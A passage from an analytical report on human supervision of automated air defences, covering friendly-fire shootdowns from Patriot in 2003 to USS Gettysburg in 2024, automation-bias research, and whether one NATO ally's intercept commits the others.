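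These positions often concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. On the destroyer, an officer was too slow to approve eight shots one by one but had plenty of time beforehand to choose the mode and the rules. Officials can truthfully say that people keep authority over a system that fires without further approval. An ally learns very little from that assurance unless officials specify whether a person will approve each target, approve a group of targets or only switch the system on.

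Porter's case is strongest for interceptors in space that must hit a missile while its engine is burning. Suppose the engine burns for 180 seconds, detection and confirmation take 60, and the interceptor needs 100 to arrive. A person would have 20 seconds to judge whether the rocket was an attack, a test or a satellite launch. Her argument is weak for a single intercontinental missile later in its flight, since the whole flight lasts about half an hour. It is somewhat stronger if there are hundreds of missiles. If Wald's two supervisors evenly divided 300 engagements over ten minutes, each would have four seconds per engagement. They could still halt the whole system, but they could not properly examine each shot.

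Allies have not agreed on how much supervision is enough. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their standards. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", which its wider doctrine links to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement at international talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia was not among them. None of these standards specifies how many targets one person may supervise or how much time that person must have to stop a shot.

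## Human supervision and mistaken shots

A person who can stop a weapon controls it only if they can tell in time that it is about to hit the wrong target. Crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft several times, even though someone could have held fire. Sometimes the machine was wrong, sometimes people misread what it showed them, and sometimes nobody had told the crew which friendly aircraft were nearby.

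### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew requested identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

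The British account describes the battery as operating autonomously, which means only that it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters while its communications equipment was on the way from the United States. The account does not name the firing mode, but Patriot was probably in semi-automatic mode, since the crew decided to launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

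The board found eight contributory factors, which fall into three groups:

- **Machines.** Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- **People and their rules.** Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms, and the rules of engagement did not protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.
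- **Coordination.** The battery lacked a wider picture of the airspace and one set of identification codes. The routes for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and the instructions for flying without working identification were misleading.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's approval was meant to catch the computer's mistakes, but they gave it before the computer could correct this one. Waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, however, and the crew had little information to tell them whether it was.

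### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootings. By his account, the second shooting happened in four steps:

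1. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was killed.

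The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. His order released the weapon, but nobody had decided to shoot at anything. The precaution required a person to approve a change in the launchers' status, when it should have required someone to check the target.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

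The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask, so the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at Patriot units. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. A defence can therefore lose the advance authority it needs after a mistaken shot, and an ally relying on that defence may have no say in the decision.

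*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 2 to 52 per cent. This rate is a share of engagements, and the chance that any one friendly aircraft flying near a battery would be hit was far smaller.

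### From operator to monitor

Hawley traces the accidents to decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were no friendly aircraft at that height, and in a nuclear war the Army would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft of all kinds. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

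After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds convinced the Army that it could trust the system. Crews who had once worked through each engagement themselves with the computer's help now mostly watched the computer do it and were supposed to step in when it went wrong.

Hawley argues that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Monitors have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and their attention fades when nothing happens for hours. They also lose practice, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automatic mode made the job even harder because it gave crews few points at which to influence a single engagement without switching the whole mode off.

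A harder job called for more training, but Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Hawley has some stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but others reached similar views. The Army's board criticised training built on "rote drills", and in 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

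### When people misread the data

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 they shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. Crew members instead reported a descending military aircraft, and the captain fired.

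The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which trained Patriot crews to trust the system, with the Navy, which had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and taught them that the equipment could be wrong. Each approach would have helped in the other service's accident, because a more sceptical Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado, and a Vincennes crew that believed its computer would have held fire. Adding people to the decision will therefore not reliably prevent mistaken shots unless they have a source of information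 that does not share the machine's error and are calm enough to use it.

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen. The cruiser mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for a cruise missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later, a second missile from the ship passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

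Link 16, the data link through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification system worked only intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was failing. A radar plane also had a fault. The Navy later found that the identification problem affected other ships too, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

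People made mistakes with the information they still had. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown". The Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and blamed him for not using everything available to him. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the ship fired automatically.

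Coordination was poor even though every unit belonged to the same navy. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing at the time and that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion. It omits the equipment faults, so someone who read only the summary would think the accident was almost entirely a human failure.

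Supervisors' power to stop the shooting was of little use. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order would have had to come within about one minute to protect the second jet. Supervisors who had lost track of the situation before the first launch could hardly have caught up that fast.

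### Kuwait and Hormuz

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

Early rumours blamed a ground battery such as Patriot, which would have repeated the pattern of 2003, but later evidence points to a pilot. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible (TWZ, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes unverified video that appears to show the two types of aircraft close together, with the Kuwaiti jet probably using heat-seeking missiles. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick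 that one accidental shot was conceivable but three were not.

Neither government appears to have published a cause by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell human failures from coordination failures. For instance, ground controllers may have directed the pilot at the wrong aircraft. If the video is genuine, however, the incident was not a failure of automated engagement, and it weakens the common assumption that a pilot who can see the target will recognise a friendly aircraft.

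Another American jet was lost on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. As on the night of the Gettysburg incident in the Red Sea, the aircraft were operating amid missile and drone attacks, when crews have the most tracks to sort and the least time for each.

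### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, as the crew that shot down the Tornado probably did, or to miss a danger because the system gave no alert. Accidents are poor evidence of how strong the bias is because the crews were also short of time, information and training, which an experiment can hold constant.

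*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI, and the researchers described some advisers as more competent than others. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

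The researchers assigned the advice, so the experiment can show what causes people to defer to a machine, which an accident report cannot. Its sample also covers several countries, which makes it more relevant to a multinational alliance. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without teammates, months of drills or an incoming missile. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often a Patriot crew would accept a wrong classification. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowledge of how a particular weapon fails.

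The pattern suggests that a short course could be worse than none if it teaches crews what a system can do without showing them its mistakes. Hawley's evidence on trained soldiers is consistent with this. In operational tests of Patriot software after 2003, crews still made errors like those made in the war, especially when the test departed from its script.

Better training may help. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a trial course in which soldiers from an operational Patriot unit practised difficult cases under expert instructors. He calls the results positive but gives no figures. The Army bought more training equipment but did not adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. Even a good course would have had limited effect, because the Army moved soldiers to new posts before they became expert.

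### Why a 1 per cent error rate is not enough

In the earlier example of a quiet day, with two hostile aircraft among 1,000, most of an accurate classifier's alerts were false. Suppose now that ten of the 1,000 tracks are hostile and that the system again misclassifies 1 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.9 hostile tracks and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones.

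| Invented situation, 1,000 tracks | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 500 hostile | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 hostile, and 50 allied aircraft that the system misjudges 20% of the time | 9.9 | 19.4 | 66% |

The same classifier is far more trustworthy during a mass attack than on an ordinary day, which supports using automatic mode against a large salvo and switching it off afterwards. This difference also explains how a crew that had good reason to trust a system in one war can misuse it in the next.

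A person who checks each flag can remove most of the errors if they judge independently. In the first row, if a supervisor catches nine in ten false flags and never rejects a true one, about one of the eleven remaining targets is harmless. If the supervisor usually defers to the computer and catches only one in five, eight of the eighteen remaining targets are harmless. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, and an ally could not distinguish them by reading the rules of engagement.

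These sums assume that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the machine's. On the Gettysburg they were related, because the sailors and the computer depended on the same faulty identification system. Human review adds very little when the supervisor and the machine both rely on the same missing identification reply.

### Allied aircraft and missing replies

The last row of the table shows why allied aircraft are a particular problem. The 50 that the system reads poorly make up a twentieth of the harmless traffic but cause slightly more than half of the false flags. If an aircraft does not answer an identification request, it may be hostile, its equipment may be broken, or someone may have failed to load the right codes.

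Two of these things went wrong with the Tornado. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked, but the Tornado did not respond. The Ministry of Defence considered a power failure the most likely reason, and the cockpit did not always warn the crew of such failures. If the failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft. The board concluded only that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

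A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned crews that identification equipment might malfunction and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer. If there was no time for that, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule makes sense for a ship alone at sea, but in a coalition it shifts the risk onto whichever ally has the least compatible equipment.

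Divided command adds to the danger of mistaken shots. In 2003 an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. British aircrews followed published routes that nobody had adequately checked against the batteries' arcs of fire. NATO's Baltic mission has one chain of command, but each new detachment has to learn the codes, the routes and the positions of the batteries. Some aircraft there belong to a partner outside the alliance, such as the drone, probably Ukrainian, that a Romanian F-16 shot down over Estonia.

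Some simple remedies would reduce errors in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. The officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an identification check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover all types of failure. Allies could do the same for each rotation without agreeing on a common firing rule.

### Whether minimal control has become normal

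Bode and Watts (2021) draw on incidents like these in *Meaning-less Human Control* to argue that air defence has lowered the standard for human control of weapons. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four types of failure in detail: the Vincennes, the Patriot shootings, and the downing of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators became passive supervisors with a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Because armed forces kept using such systems, this limited role came to seem acceptable without any government openly defending it. That practice may already have settled what counts as enough human control while diplomats are still negotiating rules for autonomous weapons.

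Bode and Watts want international law to require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado was weak in all three areas.

Hawley supplies much of the support for this argument. He writes that American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and that officials consider the requirement met if someone is sitting at the console. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also exempts most supervised air defence systems from senior review, which is consistent with the claim that governments regard these systems as unproblematic.

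Yet Hawley supports highly automated air defence where it is needed. Like Work, he expects a large salvo to overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot, so too little trust in the machine is also dangerous. His support depends on users accepting that the system can be wrong, crews becoming real experts through practice on hard cases, and the armed forces developing the system with its users' limits in mind. Others would also restrict where and when automatic mode may operate, for example by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

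Changes after 2003 are also evidence against a steady loss of human control. The Air Force reclaimed the authority to fire, and the Army added a function called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Bode and Watts know of such changes but regard them as tactical adjustments that left the spread of automation unquestioned. They cannot show how often supervision works, because they examined failures in depth but had no comparable record of engagements that a person rightly stopped. The Vincennes case also fits their argument poorly, since the ship's computer was right and its crew took an active part in identifying the target.

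The argument that restrictions keep automation safe is strongest for a ship under missile attack at sea, with no friendly aircraft in the air. It is weaker for an ally's peacetime airspace, where nearly everything on the radar is harmless and airliners and allied jets cannot simply be kept out. Governments that lend or host batteries there could ask for tests of how crews perform when their computer is wrong. A test might present a crew, without warning, with false tracks and friendly aircraft that send no identification signal, and count how many the crew refuses to shoot.

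## Whether one member's shot commits the others

The third premise of the entrapment argument is that adversaries, or the allies themselves, treat one member's shot as the act of all, whether or not the crew was right to fire. Three incidents help test this premise: Turkey's downing of a Russian bomber in 2015, the shooting down of Russian drones over Poland in September 2025, and NATO's interception of four Iranian missiles in March 2026.

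### Four kinds of commitment

Someone who says that a shot "commits" an alliance may mean any of four things:

- Legal duty: a treaty obliges the other members to act.
- Operational involvement: their radars, bases, staff or weapons contribute to the shot, or take on new tasks because of it.
- Political pressure: allies or voters expect support that a government would rather not give.
- Enemy attribution: the adversary believes that all the members are responsible and may strike any of them.

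An ally can be committed in one of these ways but not the others. Spain hosts American destroyers that patrol the eastern Mediterranean, so it is operationally involved when one of them fires, even though no Spanish personnel operate the weapon. Luxembourg has no comparable role, but it has the same duties as Spain under the North Atlantic Treaty.

Enemy attribution is the most dangerous of the four because a government can't decide whom Moscow or Tehran will blame, even though it can read a treaty narrowly, withdraw a radar crew or refuse a request from Washington.

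### Why an intercept does not trigger Article 5

Shooting down a missile creates no duty under Article 5, which applies when someone attacks an ally. The incoming missile could create one, but a successful intercept makes that less likely. An armed attack typically involves damage, destruction, injury or death, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO Article 5 in light of Iran missile incident near Türkiye* (2026), which draws on a BBC Türkçe report. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO intercepts Iranian ballistic missile headed for Turkey* reports that the missile of 4 March 2026 caused no casualties and that Turkish officials identified the fragment that fell in Hatay as part of the interceptor.

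A government could still argue that a deliberate launch is an armed attack even if defences stop it. It would have to persuade all its allies, because the Council decides by consensus whether a case qualifies. The state under attack must also request or accept collective action, so it can keep the alliance from formally entering a conflict on its behalf by doing neither.

Even if the allies agreed that Article 5 applied, each would choose how to help. One ally could send a Patriot battery while another sent money or medical teams. An ally that did nothing would probably breach the treaty, but the others could not force it to fight.

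Retaliation is the more realistic legal path from a shot to a war. If Russia had answered the loss of its bomber in 2015 by attacking the base of the Turkish fighters, the allies would have had to decide whether Turkey had suffered an armed attack. Some might have objected that Turkey had used force unlawfully first, since Article 5 is based on the right of self-defence. The allies would have faced that decision even though no NATO commander had ordered the shot, so leaving the authority to fire with each nation doesn't protect the other members from the legal consequences. If a commander follows rules they helped to write, they at least have some influence over how often they face such decisions.

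### Legal responsibility for a shot under NATO command

Responsibility for a wrongful shot is separate from the duty to defend an ally. International law normally attributes a soldier's conduct to the soldier's own state. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a panel of jurists that drafts statements of international law, proposed a rule for forces that a state lends to an international organisation. Article 7 makes the organisation responsible for the forces' conduct if it has "effective control" over that conduct. The commission had UN peacekeepers particularly in mind.

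In a thesis, Violante concludes that Article 7 goes beyond settled custom and that states and organisations do not yet apply it uniformly. In NATO's air defence, the organisation's staff work together with members' forces, which act on its behalf and apply its rules. Violante finds the law uncertain in each of these situations.

Suppose an Italian pilot under the air operations centre at Uedem destroys a light aircraft, mistaking it for a drone. There would be a strong case against Italy. According to NATO doctrine quoted by Rosen, no NATO commander has "full command" of the forces states assign, because states delegate only operational command or control. Italy could have imposed a caveat or recalled the jet, and it could still discipline the pilot. The case against NATO would be stronger if officers at Uedem had identified the target and ordered the shot than if the pilot alone had misjudged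 it. A tribunal might also hold both Italy and NATO responsible.

If one pilot made a mistake, the other members' agreement to the rules of engagement would be a weak reason to blame them. They would share more of the blame if one of those rules had caused the error, for example by classing every slow aircraft without a transponder as hostile, and more still if a machine had applied that rule with nobody checking the target.

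A state can also become responsible by helping another state act unlawfully. Helping with lawful self-defence does not count, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. On the blog's view, the American and Israeli attacks on Iran are unlawful, so knowingly supporting them would count. An ally's radar could support both defence and attack, since measurements of an Iranian launch can guide an interceptor that protects Turkey or help a bomber find the launcher. The ally's legal position would then depend on how the recipient used the data, which an ally that supplies a shared network may be unable to find out.

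A state can also stop a missile without joining a war. Boyemans (2025), in *Defending Territorial Integrity in case of Aerial Incursions*, sets out the rule that neutral states must keep the aircraft of warring states out of their airspace, using force if necessary. If the rule extends to missiles, a neutral Turkey was entitled to have a missile shot down over its territory even if it was aimed elsewhere. Boyemans adds that the relationship between neutrality and the UN Charter is still contentious.

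Hosting foreign forces is harder to reconcile with neutrality than interception is. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait all claimed not to be parties to the war with Iran. Lawfare, an American legal publication, questions whether that position is legally sustainable when foreign bases on a state's soil support attacks. Turkey's position was stronger because it had closed its airspace to the American and Israeli operations.

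Premise 3 has little legal support, because no rule makes every member automatically responsible when one fires. But an adversary could still retaliate against other members without waiting for a tribunal's ruling or accepting it.

### A Russian bomber on the Turkish border, 2015

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said the bomber had been in its airspace for 17 seconds and had ignored ten warnings in five minutes. Russia said the plane had never left Syrian airspace. Fighters on the ground killed one of the two crew members as he parachuted down.

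When Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 near the Syrian border in 2015, its forces acted on authority pre-delegated by Turkey alone. After Syria shot down a Turkish jet in 2012, Turkey had changed its rules of engagement so that its forces would treat military aircraft approaching from Syria as threats. By Turkey's account, the Su-24 was in its airspace for 17 seconds. That would not have been enough time to consult anyone, although the warnings gave the Turkish chain of command a few minutes to prepare.

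Turkey's allies met only after the shot, in an extraordinary session of the North Atlantic Council the same day. Turkey had requested the session without invoking Article 4. The Council expressed solidarity with Turkey and support for its territorial integrity, and the Secretary General called for calm.

Russia directed most of its response at Turkey, whose pilot had fired. Its economic sanctions restricted imports of Turkish food and stopped charter flights carrying Russian tourists to Turkey. Russia did not attack Turkey or any other NATO member. Relations recovered after President Erdoğan expressed regret in June 2016.

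The Turkish decision had some consequences for the other allies, although their governments had played no part in it. Russia also moved S-400 air defence missiles to its base in Syria, which added to the danger for American and other coalition aircraft flying there against Islamic State. Rachel Rizzo of the Atlantic Council recalls in Momtaz's *Should NATO Have Shot Down Russian Planes Violating Estonian Airspace?* (2025) that the incident caused "immense tension" between NATO and Russia.

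Rizzo thinks Turkey sent Moscow a clear message that violations have consequences. Jaanika Merilo, an Estonian academic, cautions in the same collection against using the case as a model for the Baltic, because Turkey fired in a combat environment after repeated warnings, not during a peacetime patrol. The case is also a limited test of premise 3, because a Turkish pilot fired under Turkish rules and Russia could easily blame Turkey alone. Russia might have blamed other states too if the pilot had been on a NATO mission.

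### Drones over Poland, September 2025

Polish jets and Dutch F-35s both fired on the drones that entered Poland on 10 September 2025. SACEUR, General Grynkewich, said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States European Command* (2026) that the Dutch jets were "operating under NATO command and control". The Dutch pilots were therefore defending Polish territory under a commander from a third member state.

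Much of the authority had existed for years. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told Momtaz that NATO activated its defence plans on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In her view, the shots over Poland demonstrated the "broad authorities" that those plans give SACEUR. If she is right, a decision made in February 2022 covered Dutch shots three and a half years later. Poland could also have relied on its right to defend its own airspace, and no public account makes clear which authority the Polish pilots acted under.

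The Article 4 talks that day followed the shooting, and Poland did not invoke Article 5. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and it did not retaliate against the Netherlands.

The main result for allies was more military work. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry to strengthen air defence from the Baltic to the Black Sea. Breaking Defense's *Rutte holds back on Poland's drone shoot down plan* reports that the operation mainly used British, Danish, French and German forces. Grynkewich told senators that it connects separate air and missile defences along the eastern flank. DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the alliance was also replacing its standing air defence plan. That work preceded the summer change to the Baltic mission.

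These governments chose to contribute, so Eastern Sentry is not evidence that the shots compelled them to. But crews from four more countries might now have to decide whether to fire at a Russian aircraft. A government that sent jets out of solidarity could become involved in the next incident even if it took no part in the first.

Leaders also disagreed afterwards about how readily to shoot in future. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, promised that Poland would shoot down objects violating its territory "without discussion". Rutte answered that readiness to defend the alliance did not mean "we will always immediately shoot down a plane", according to Breaking Defense. On the same day, Lithuania's parliament approved a plan for its forces to shoot down drones that violated its airspace.

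Justyna Gotkowska of OSW, the Warsaw research centre, told Momtaz that Russia might want to fragment the allies, and that any national decision to shoot down Russian planes could divide them. She therefore wanted allies to agree in advance on the scenarios in which they would fire. On her account, the member that fires may get too little support, which is the opposite of what the entrapment argument predicts. Prior agreement would address both fears, since it would reassure the reluctant allies as well as the exposed one.

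### Four Iranian missiles, March 2026

NATO defences destroyed missiles heading for Turkey on 4, 9, 13 and 30 March 2026. According to the Turkish defence ministry, they destroyed the first before it reached Turkish airspace and the second after it had entered (Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences intercepted third missile from Iran*). The fourth had also entered Turkish airspace, according to Toksabay and Gumrukcu (2026, *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile*).

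NATO also alerted land-based and sea-based missile defences during the first response, which took less than ten minutes, according to SHAPE. SHAPE did not name the systems, but any country hosting one of the land-based ones may have become operationally involved before its ministers knew about the missile.

The commander of NATO's Air Command raised the alliance's alert level a day before the Council endorsed the step, and recommended keeping it there until the threat from Iran subsided. A single government can normally block a new measure in the Council, but once a commander has acted within delegated powers, a government that opposes the measure presumably has to persuade the others to reverse it. No member objected on this occasion.

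Turkey requested neither Article 4 talks nor collective defence under Article 5. On the first day it urged all parties to avoid further escalation, and it did not answer when Reuters asked about Article 4 (Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences destroyed incoming Iran missile*). After the second missile, NATO sources told Euronews that they saw no sign of Turkey starting formal proceedings. The meeting of 5 March shows that allies can consult without invoking either article.

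#### Whose ships fired

All the known shots came from American ships. The Pentagon would not identify the platform at first, but an unnamed defence official told Business Insider (*US Navy destroyers are firing top interceptors to bring down Iranian missiles*, 2026) that US destroyers had used SM-3 interceptors on the first three occasions. USS Oscar Austin fired on 13 March. No ship appears to have been publicly linked to the 30 March intercept.

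Turkey's defence ministry credited NATO with the interception, while an American military source quoted by Turkish Minute credited a US Navy ship. Both accounts can be true, since an American ship can fire under NATO command. A NATO interception was easier for Ankara to accept publicly than an American one, because Ankara was trying to stay out of the American war.

Grynkewich's two posts add to the ambiguity. As SACEUR he commands NATO's missile defence, and as head of US European Command he commands American forces in the region. An order to a US destroyer could have come through either chain of command. If it came through NATO's, the alliance may share legal responsibility for the shot; otherwise the United States probably bears it alone. SHAPE described the first intercept as NATO's, but the alliance has not published the orders.

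#### A defender that was also at war

US European Command was supporting the attack on Iran at the same time. Grynkewich told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 March that his forces in the eastern Mediterranean and elsewhere were both defending allied territory and projecting power into the Middle East. A Navy photograph published with Al-Monitor's *Iran's targeting of Turkey unlikely to upend Ankara's strategic balancing act* (2026) shows the destroyer USS Milius firing a Tomahawk cruise missile from the eastern Mediterranean on 3 March as part of the war. The next day, a US destroyer in the same sea shot down the first missile heading for Turkey.

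Some of these ships also defend Israel. *U.S. general warns Pentagon he lacks sufficient forces to protect Israel* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean have shot down missiles aimed at Israel. By late July Grynkewich was warning that without another destroyer he would have to put the defence of the American homeland ahead of Israel's. Five of the Navy's destroyers, including the Oscar Austin, were then based at Rota, Spain.

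Iranian commanders would have found it hard to tell from a ship's position whether it was there to protect Turkey, protect Israel or attack Iran. They could reasonably treat all American destroyers as enemies whether or not they had intercepted any missiles, because the United States had been bombing Iran since 28 February. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether intercepting a missile turns a neutral country into an enemy.

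The missiles' intended targets are also unclear. Turkish Minute relayed that the American military source told Michael Weiss of The Insider that the first was aimed at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey that American forces use. Anonymous Turkish officials said the target was a base in Cyprus, according to FDD's *NATO's Downing of an Iranian Ballistic Missile Over Turkey* (2026). Britain has two bases there. If the Turkish officials were right, Turkey merely lay under the flight path, and Britain would have had a better claim than Turkey to have been attacked.

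#### What followed

Turkey protested to Tehran after each of the first three launches and summoned the Iranian ambassador. Iran denied authorising them and asked for a joint investigation. NATO strengthened its missile defences in the region, and a US Patriot system went to Malatya province to protect the Kürecik radar, as Gumrukcu reported. No NATO member entered the war because of the intercepts.

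Iran's denials may have been false, but they suggest that it did not want a conflict with Turkey or NATO. *NATO's Southern Exposure*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, raises the more worrying possibility that the killing of Iran's leaders left targeting decisions detached from any strategy. In that case, Iran may have no single view of whom to hold responsible, because the officers launching missiles might not share the foreign ministry's view.

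In August the Financial Times reported that Iran had considered attacking American military targets in Europe if President Trump escalated the war. The Jerusalem Post's *NATO is prepared to retaliate in case of strikes from Iran* reported that a NATO official responded by citing the four successful intercepts as evidence of the alliance's strength. If the Financial Times report is accurate, an ally that hosts American forces has reason to fear an attack. The reported danger comes from those forces and from American escalation, so it would exist even if NATO had never fired an interceptor for Turkey.

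Evidence of political pressure is easier to find. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called the first missile an opportunity and urged the Trump administration to demand that Turkey take a clear stance against Iran, open its airspace and allow American operations from its bases. It added that Washington could offer Patriots to protect Turkish airspace. A Patriot system arrived within ten days, but nothing in Ankara's public response suggests that Turkey gave up its neutrality in exchange. Analysts quoted by Al-Monitor had expected Turkey to keep balancing between Iran and its Western allies.

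NATO's Secretary General, Rutte, added to the pressure on other members by associating the whole alliance with an attack that several of them had declined to join. On 5 March he told Gray that NATO supported the American strikes because Iran was "close to becoming a threat to Europe as well". In July he again defended American strikes, while Trump voiced disappointment that some allies had refused to join a war he had launched without consulting them, according to Associated Press' *NATO chief supports US military strikes on Iran* (2026). An adversary could more reasonably infer shared responsibility for the war from Rutte's words than from an interceptor fired at a missile over Turkey.

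### How far the cases count against the premise

| | Su-24, 2015 | Poland, 2025 | Turkey, 2026 |
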